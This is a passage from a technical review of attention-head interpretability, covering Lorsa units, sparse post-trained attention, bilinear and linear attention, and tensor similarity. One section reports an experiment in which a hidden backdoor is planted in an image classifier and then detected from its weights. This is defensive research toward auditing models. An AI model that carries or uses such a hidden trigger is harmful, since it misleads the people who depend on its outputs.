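| Parameters, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

About a quarter of the units drew on several original heads. In Pythia-160M, for example, two heads contribute almost equally to a unit that copies the word "you" by induction. In Llama, one of the units that process "36+62=" responds when the first number is between 27 and 43, another when its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and a third when its last digit is 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 satisfies all three conditions.

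He et al. also had a language model explain the units and tested the explanations. Lorsa units scored higher than autoencoder features for attention outputs in 6 of 24 comparisons, lower in 3 and about the same in 15. Lorsa units are therefore roughly as easy to interpret as autoencoder features, with the advantage that each has its own attention pattern.

However, more than half of the units were inactive, which wasted most of the computation. According to *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025), starting training from the subspaces that the original heads use greatly reduces the number of inactive units. He et al. also failed in early attempts to find units that work together through their queries or keys, as the heads in an induction circuit do.

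Luger and colleagues' more basic objection is that Lorsa must use separate units to copy "you", surnames and so on by induction, even though copying any word this way may be a single function with many output directions. The units' query-key forms also still have many dimensions, so their scores are as hard to explain as before.

Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* combines Lorsa with feature attributions to explain attention scores. It describes replacements for both the attention and MLP layers of Qwen3-1.7B. The attention replacements have about 16,000 units per layer, of which 64 are active at a time. For each unit, an attribution graph can list the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to its attention. These pairs explain the replacement's scores, which may differ from those of the original heads.

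Instead of replacing the heads, one can retrain a model so that they are easier to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate to every pair of positions:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} G_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad P(G_{ij} = 1) = \text{sigmoid}\big(q_i^T k_j\big).$$

The gate $G_{ij}$ is either 0 (closed) or 1 (open). Training reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss close to a target. Each gate depends only on its own query and key, so a sum over feature pairs can explain whether it opens without considering competing keys. Softmax still sets the weights of the query-key pairs with open gates, but a closed gate sets its pair's weight to zero. If all of a query's gates are closed, the head moves no information to that position.

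The retrained GPT-2 used only 0.22% of its attention connections, and the retrained OLMo-7B used 0.44%. GPT-2's loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50, and OLMo-7B's rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. The GPT-2 model processed texts of only 64 tokens, so it is unclear whether attention could be this sparse in longer texts.

The sparse models had much smaller circuits. In a copying task, Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads to account for 90% of the original GPT-2's preference for the right letter, but only 9 to account for the same share in the sparse one. On other tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. In ten attribution graphs, explaining 90% of the influence between two features took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions on average.

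For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from "large" to the prediction "small", compared with more than forty in the original. Features for "opposite" and "large" acted mainly through the keys. In the French example in Claude, the "opposite" features acted through the queries, so the two models seem to combine similar information in different ways, although Draye and colleagues regard the two results as consistent.

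These explanations apply to the retrained model. The original GPT-2 may use a different mechanism even though its loss is similar, and the fall from 61 heads to 9 suggests that retraining reorganised at least some of the computation.

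## Attention trained without softmax

Draye and colleagues retrained models to have sparser attention but kept softmax. Other researchers remove it and train from scratch. If a head uses its scores directly as weights, its output is

$$h_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}} \sum_{j \le i} \big(x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j\big)\, W_{OV}\, x_j.$$

Each term multiplies one coordinate of $x_i$ by two coordinates of $x_j$, so the head is a polynomial of degree three in the residual stream. For the small head from the earlier sections, the first coordinate of the output is always zero and the second is

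$$\sum_{j \le i} x_{i,1}\,\big(4\,x_{j,1}^2 - 2\,x_{j,1}x_{j,2} - 2\,x_{j,2}^2\big).$$

At the third position, the three terms are 4, −2 and 0, so the output is (0, 2) instead of (0, 0.31). The coefficients 4, −2 and −2 come directly from the weights and describe the head's behavior on any text. Each term also depends on only one key, so a higher score for one key no longer reduces the weight on the others.

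### Linear attention

The sum can be rearranged so that the query comes last:

$$\sum_{j \le i} v_j\,(k_j^T q_i) = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} v_j k_j^T\Big)\, q_i.$$

The matrix in brackets has a fixed size, and each new token adds one term to it. For a head of dimension 64, the matrix holds 4,096 numbers however long the text is. An ordinary head must keep every key and value, which comes to 131,072 numbers after 1,024 tokens.

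Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, used this rearrangement to make transformers faster. They called the method linear attention because its cost grows linearly with the length of the text, whereas the cost of softmax attention grows with the square. The name does not mean that the head is a linear map. Their version isn't a pure polynomial either. It passes queries and keys through a function $\phi$ that makes every coordinate positive, then divides by the sum of the weights:

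$$r_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} \phi(q_i)^T \phi(k_j)\; v_j}{\sum_{j \le i} \phi(q_i)^T \phi(k_j)}.$$

The weights therefore still sum to 1, so a larger weight on one key leaves less for the others. Katharopoulos and colleagues reported results close to those of softmax on image generation and speech recognition, with generation up to 4,000 times faster on very long sequences.

### Bilinear attention

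Researchers who want a polynomial for its own sake often use bilinear attention, which gives each head two query-key forms and multiplies their scores:

$$A_{ij} = \big(x_i^T W_{QK}^{(1)} x_j\big)\big(x_i^T W_{QK}^{(2)} x_j\big).$$

The weight has degree four and the value adds one more, so the layer is a polynomial of degree five. A key gets a large positive weight if both scores are strongly positive or both are strongly negative, and a negative weight if their signs differ.

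In these models, a sum over pairs of features explains the attention weights as well as the scores. In an earlier example with ten keys, two terms each added 3 to a key's score, but neither had a fixed share of the resulting weight. In a head that uses raw scores as weights, each term would add exactly 3 to the weight. In bilinear attention, the weight also includes products of terms, each with a definite coefficient. Composition is also simpler to describe, because substituting one layer into the next gives another polynomial. Two bilinear attention layers form a polynomial of degree 25, and in principle its coefficients determine everything the model computes.

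These coefficients are too numerous to list. For a residual stream of width 256, the table for a single layer would have $256^6$ entries, or about 280 trillion, so practical methods have to work with the weight matrices that generate it.

### Comparing models by their weights

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, developed such a method to measure how similar two polynomial models are. Comparing weights directly is unreliable because different weights can compute the same function. Comparing outputs on a dataset misses any behaviour that the dataset does not trigger. Their measure, tensor similarity, is the cosine similarity of the two functions $f$ and $g$ over all inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution:

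$$\text{sim}(f, g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x) \cdot g(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)\|^2}}.$$

For polynomials, these averages have exact formulas in terms of the weights, so the calculation needs no data. For example, the functions $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ have a similarity of 1/3.

The measure comes with a guarantee that the similarity is 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other. Take the quadratic forms $x^T B x$ and $x^T B^T x$ with

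$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrices $B$ and $B^T$ have no nonzero entries in the same position, so their entry-by-entry cosine similarity is 0. But their quadratic forms both compute $x_1 x_2$, so their tensor similarity is 1.

For deep models, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues calculate the measure layer by layer and account only for rearrangements within each layer, because recognising every pair of equivalent polynomials would require expanding the whole model. A two-layer model can compute $x_1^2 x_2^2$ by multiplying $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ or by squaring $x_1 x_2$, and no rearrangement within a layer turns one into the other. A score of 1 still proves that two deep models are equivalent, but a lower score no longer proves that they differ.

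The team tested the measure on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a specific trigger activates. They trained an image classifier to read house numbers, then continued training after adding a small black diamond to 10% of the images and relabelling those images "9". The classifier classified 96% of images with the diamond as "9", and its accuracy on clean test images was 81%. For each measure, the table shows how much more similar two checkpoints were when both came from before the backdoor was inserted, or both from after, than when one came from before and the other from after.

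| Measure | Difference in similarity |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole model | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for "9" only | 0.43 |

Tensor similarity detected the change without any images and identified the affected digit. Comparing outputs on triggered images worked better, but that requires knowing the trigger. The test is still far from an audit of a language model, because the classifier had a single bilinear layer and no attention, and the method needed checkpoints from before the attack.

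The language model in the study has two layers of bilinear attention, no MLPs and 2.9 million parameters. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared 101 checkpoints from its training. Tensor similarity showed several distinct phases with sharp transitions, while other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. The researchers did not work out which heads changed at each transition, and they acknowledge that their experiments give better support for using the method to detect changes than to locate the components responsible. Another limitation is that the Gaussian inputs differ from the vectors that real text produces, so a low similarity may reflect differences that would not appear on any real text.

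### The cost in performance

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite an experiment by one of their coauthors as evidence that bilinear transformers can compete with standard ones. The coauthor trained four language models, each with about 500 million parameters, on web text and compared how much data they needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Each model combined softmax or bilinear attention with SwiGLU or bilinear layers, which are SwiGLU layers without the SiLU function. The choice between SwiGLU and bilinear layers made almost no difference. The fully polynomial model, with bilinear attention and bilinear layers, needed about 4% more batches than the standard model with softmax attention and SwiGLU layers.

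The coauthor's estimate is much wider, from 15% worse to 10% better than softmax. Bilinear attention had about 10% more parameters because of its extra queries and keys. Softmax attention ran faster because its code was optimised, but the comparison assumed equal speed per step. In smaller models, the polynomial variants did much worse, possibly because the training recipe had been tuned for softmax at that size. The 500-million-parameter models normalised their queries and keys, so the polynomial variants at that size were not strictly polynomial.

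Readers suggested counting arithmetic operations instead of measuring time, which depends on the hardware. One asked whether scaling should be tested first, because an architecture that falls behind at larger sizes could not replace softmax in leading models. The coauthor agreed that scaling deserves study but prioritised interpreting the models, arguing that small, specialised and highly reliable models would be useful even if the architecture scaled badly.

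Polynomial attention could take less computation than softmax attention on long texts. Katharopoulos and colleagues calculated that a polynomial of degree two in the query-key product does so when the number of tokens exceeds the square of the head dimension. This threshold is 4,096 tokens for a head of dimension 64 and 16,384 for one of dimension 128.

### The exponential and the denominator

Mongaras and Larson (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, tested softmax's exponential and its denominator separately. They start from the series

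$$e^{q \cdot k} = 1 + q \cdot k + \frac{(q \cdot k)^2}{2} + \frac{(q \cdot k)^3}{6} + \dots$$

Linear attention keeps only the term $q \cdot k$. The term in $(q \cdot k)^n$ allows products of $n$ coordinates of the query with $n$ coordinates of the key. It can also run with a fixed-size memory, but that memory has $d_\text{head}^n$ rows.

In Llama-style models with about 300 million parameters, every form of linear attention tested had a clearly higher loss than softmax. Adding powers of the score up to the tenth made the difference negligible. This is impractical as a replacement for softmax, since the tenth power would need about $10^{18}$ rows for a head of dimension 64. The result also doesn't show that the series could replace softmax in a model that has already been trained. At a score of −3, the series gives 0.053 where the exponential gives 0.050, but at −6 it gives 6.0 where the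 exponential gives 0.0025. A model trained with the series can learn to avoid such scores.

The exact denominator in softmax mattered less than the exponential. When Mongaras and Larson instead divided each head's output by its norm, the training curves matched those of softmax, including in models with 2 billion parameters, although they cut some of these larger runs short. Replacing the exponential with a simpler function made the models much worse regardless of the normalisation. They concluded that softmax attention works because it combines the exponential with some form of normalisation.

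Dividing by the output's length, as this substitute for softmax does, makes a head no easier to analyse because the head remains nonlinear in the ways that matter most for interpreting its scores. Any constant added to all scores still cancels, and the ratio between two keys' weights is the same as under softmax.

### Which parts of attention can go

Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, removed more than softmax. They trained models with 500 million parameters on 15 billion tokens and changed attention in every layer or every second layer. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

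| Attention in the changed layers | Every layer | Every second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 38.1 | – |
| Series up to the second power | 47.9 | 39.4 |
| Pattern computed from one fixed text | 79.1 | 38.5 |
| Pattern computed from fixed random vectors | 84.8 | 39.3 |
| Scores computed from token embeddings only | 79.9 | 38.7 |
| Softmax, but no comparison of queries with keys | about 90,000 | 39.4 |
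| No attention, only a small MLP | 993.5 | 45.8 |

The second-power series raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about a quarter when used everywhere, while bilinear attention needed 4% more training data. These results don't contradict each other, because the figures measure different things and bilinear attention also has a second set of queries and keys.

The rows with fixed patterns describe layers whose attention pattern is the same for every text, so apart from normalisation each head in them is exactly the linear map $A \otimes W_{OV}$. With such patterns in every layer, the models could hardly predict the last word of a passage when it depended on the wider context. Accuracy was 1.4% with the pattern from a fixed text, compared with 22.9% for the standard model. Accuracy rose to 20.3% with softmax attention in every second layer, so a model can do without text-dependent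 attention in half its layers if the other half still has it.

Xue and colleagues also deleted the changed layers from the finished hybrid models, and performance fell to chance. They take this as evidence that these simple layers contribute, but the evidence is weak because a network that loses half its attention layers without retraining is likely to fail anyway.

### In-context regression

Much of the theory of in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input, also leaves out softmax. The usual task is linear regression. The input lists $n$ vectors $x_\ell$, each with a number $y_\ell = w \cdot x_\ell$, and the model must predict the number for a new vector $x_q$ without knowing $w$. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, gives the prediction

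$$\hat{y}_q = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} y_\ell\,(x_\ell \cdot x_q),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. A head without softmax can compute exactly this, with $x_\ell \cdot x_q$ as the scores and $y_\ell$ as the values. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) analysed how such a head learns the task, and according to *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026), attention without softmax is still a common proxy in this field. *Context Collapse* (2026) defends the choice on the grounds that the mathematics is tractable and the loss surface resembles that of standard transformers.

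A single softmax layer does less well on this task. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) found that one head could not match gradient descent and that two heads did much better. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* shows how softmax heads can imitate linear ones in pairs. If one head uses the scores multiplied by a small number $\gamma$ and the other uses them multiplied by $-\gamma$, the small-score approximation gives

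$$\frac{1}{2\gamma}\Big(\text{softmax}(\gamma s)_j - \text{softmax}(-\gamma s)_j\Big) \approx \frac{s_j - \bar{s}}{n}.$$

The constant parts of the two patterns cancel, and what remains is linear in the scores.

Very long inputs can also make softmax linear, even when the scores are large. If the attended vectors come from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the score of $x$ is $u \cdot x$, the softmax average over infinitely many vectors is exactly $\mu + \Sigma u$. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) proves that, for regression, softmax attention trained on long enough inputs comes arbitrarily close to the best possible error. The vectors in a language model are not Gaussian, so it is unclear how much of this applies to text.

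Softmax has one clear advantage even in this simple task. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* trained both kinds of attention on prompts of 40 examples and tested them on prompts of 10 to 100. Beyond 40, the error of softmax attention kept falling, but that of linear attention rose. The linear model's weights include a fixed factor of 1/40, so with 80 examples it sums twice as many terms and its prediction is about twice as large as it should be. Softmax avoids this problem because it divides by a sum that grows with the number of examples.

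Other functions that divide by a sum generalised to longer inputs too, even when they used $1 + Cs$ in place of the exponential. So regression needs the denominator but not the exponential, whereas Mongaras and Larson found that language models need the exponential. Much of this difference comes from the tasks, since regression averages over all examples while a language model often has to pick out one token. Bilinear attention has neither the exponential nor the denominator, so it may also have trouble with texts longer than those it was trained on.

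### Replacing trained softmax layers

A softmax layer may still behave almost linearly once trained. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) tested this by training a linear attention layer to reproduce the recorded outputs of one softmax layer, then putting it in that layer's place. This is the loosest of the senses of "linearise" given earlier, because it changes the function and fits new weights.

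From the second layer on, the replacement worked very well when the input vectors had enough dimensions. It failed in the first layer, which copies the previous token's vector into the current position. To copy, a head must single out one position, which softmax can do almost exactly.

The task favoured linear attention, however. The sequences were lists of vectors in which a hidden matrix turned each vector into the next, so the best strategy was to estimate that matrix by regression. An induction head would instead look for the most similar earlier vector and copy what followed it. That strategy becomes much less accurate as the number of dimensions grows, and the linear replacement worked best in high dimensions. von Oswald and colleagues also replaced only one layer at a time, so errors could not accumulate. Text often repeats tokens exactly, and induction heads rely on this repetition.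 The experiment shows that training can produce nearly linear softmax layers when the task favours them, but language models may have few such layers.

### Would the findings carry over?

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that polynomial models are worth studying even if no one adopts them at scale, because they are nontrivial networks that researchers can analyze with algebra. If a method fails on such a model, softmax cannot be the cause.

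A model can be hard to understand even when its algebra is exact. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained networks with six layers of linear attention. They could describe each head with 16 numbers instead of 3,200 with almost no loss of accuracy, but they found the resulting formula hard to interpret and turned to other methods. The coauthor who ran the 500-million-parameter comparison has since reported that it is very hard to reverse-engineer how polynomial models do even small language tasks, and not yet possible to reverse-engineer a model the size of GPT-2 Small.

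The main doubt is whether softmax models use the same mechanisms. The same coauthor notes that bilinear attention produces denser patterns than softmax and expects attention to differ more between the two kinds of model than the MLP layers do. The difference could affect what heads learn. For example, if the right key has a score of 6 and a competitor has 3, softmax gives the right key about 20 times as much weight, while squaring the scores gives it 4 times as much. If training doubles all the scores, the ratio rises to about 400 under softmax but stays at 4 with squares. A softmax head can therefore become more selective by scaling up its scores, while a bilinear head has to bring the competitor's scores close to zero. The two heads may need quite different query-key forms to do the same job.

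This objection applies less to the output-value map, which is linear in both kinds of model. Training matched models with and without softmax and comparing their circuits would provide the most useful evidence about the query-key side. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared only checkpoints of the same polynomial language model.

### Linear attention in recent large models

Some large models now use descendants of linear attention in most of their layers, mainly to reduce the computation needed to process long texts. The Qwen3.5 models use Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers. According to 李 (2026), in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*, 34 of the 45 layers in GLM-5.3-Flash use another type, apparently Kimi Delta Attention. Kimi built its 2.8-trillion-parameter K3 model on the same mechanism, and Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up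 version of the earlier Kimi Linear.

These layers have no softmax, but they are not the simple polynomials described above. Dborin (2026), in *You Could Have Come Up With Kimi Delta Attention*, derives the mechanism step by step from plain linear attention. Its memory $S_t$ changes with each token:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\text{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,\big(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^T\big) + \beta_t\, v_t k_t^T, \qquad r_t = \frac{S_t\, q_t}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}}.$$

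The numbers in $\alpha_t$ make old information fade, and $\beta_t$ controls how strongly the new value replaces what the memory holds for that key. Suppose two tokens have the same key, of length 1, but different values $v_1$ and $v_2$. If nothing fades and $\beta_t = 1$, a query equal to that key retrieves only $v_2$, whereas plain linear attention returns $v_1 + v_2$.

Expanding the formula gives the weight that position $t$ puts on an earlier value $v_j$:

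$$\frac{\beta_j}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}}\; k_j^T \left[\,\prod_{m=j+1}^{t} \text{Diag}(\alpha_m)\,\big(I - \beta_m k_m k_m^T\big)\right] q_t.$$

The output is still a weighted sum of values, so the output-value analysis still applies, apart from any gates or normalisation that follow. But the weight on a token depends on every token between it and the query. The same pair of query and key residual vectors can therefore get different weights in different texts, even at the same distance, so no fixed query-key form can give the pair's score.
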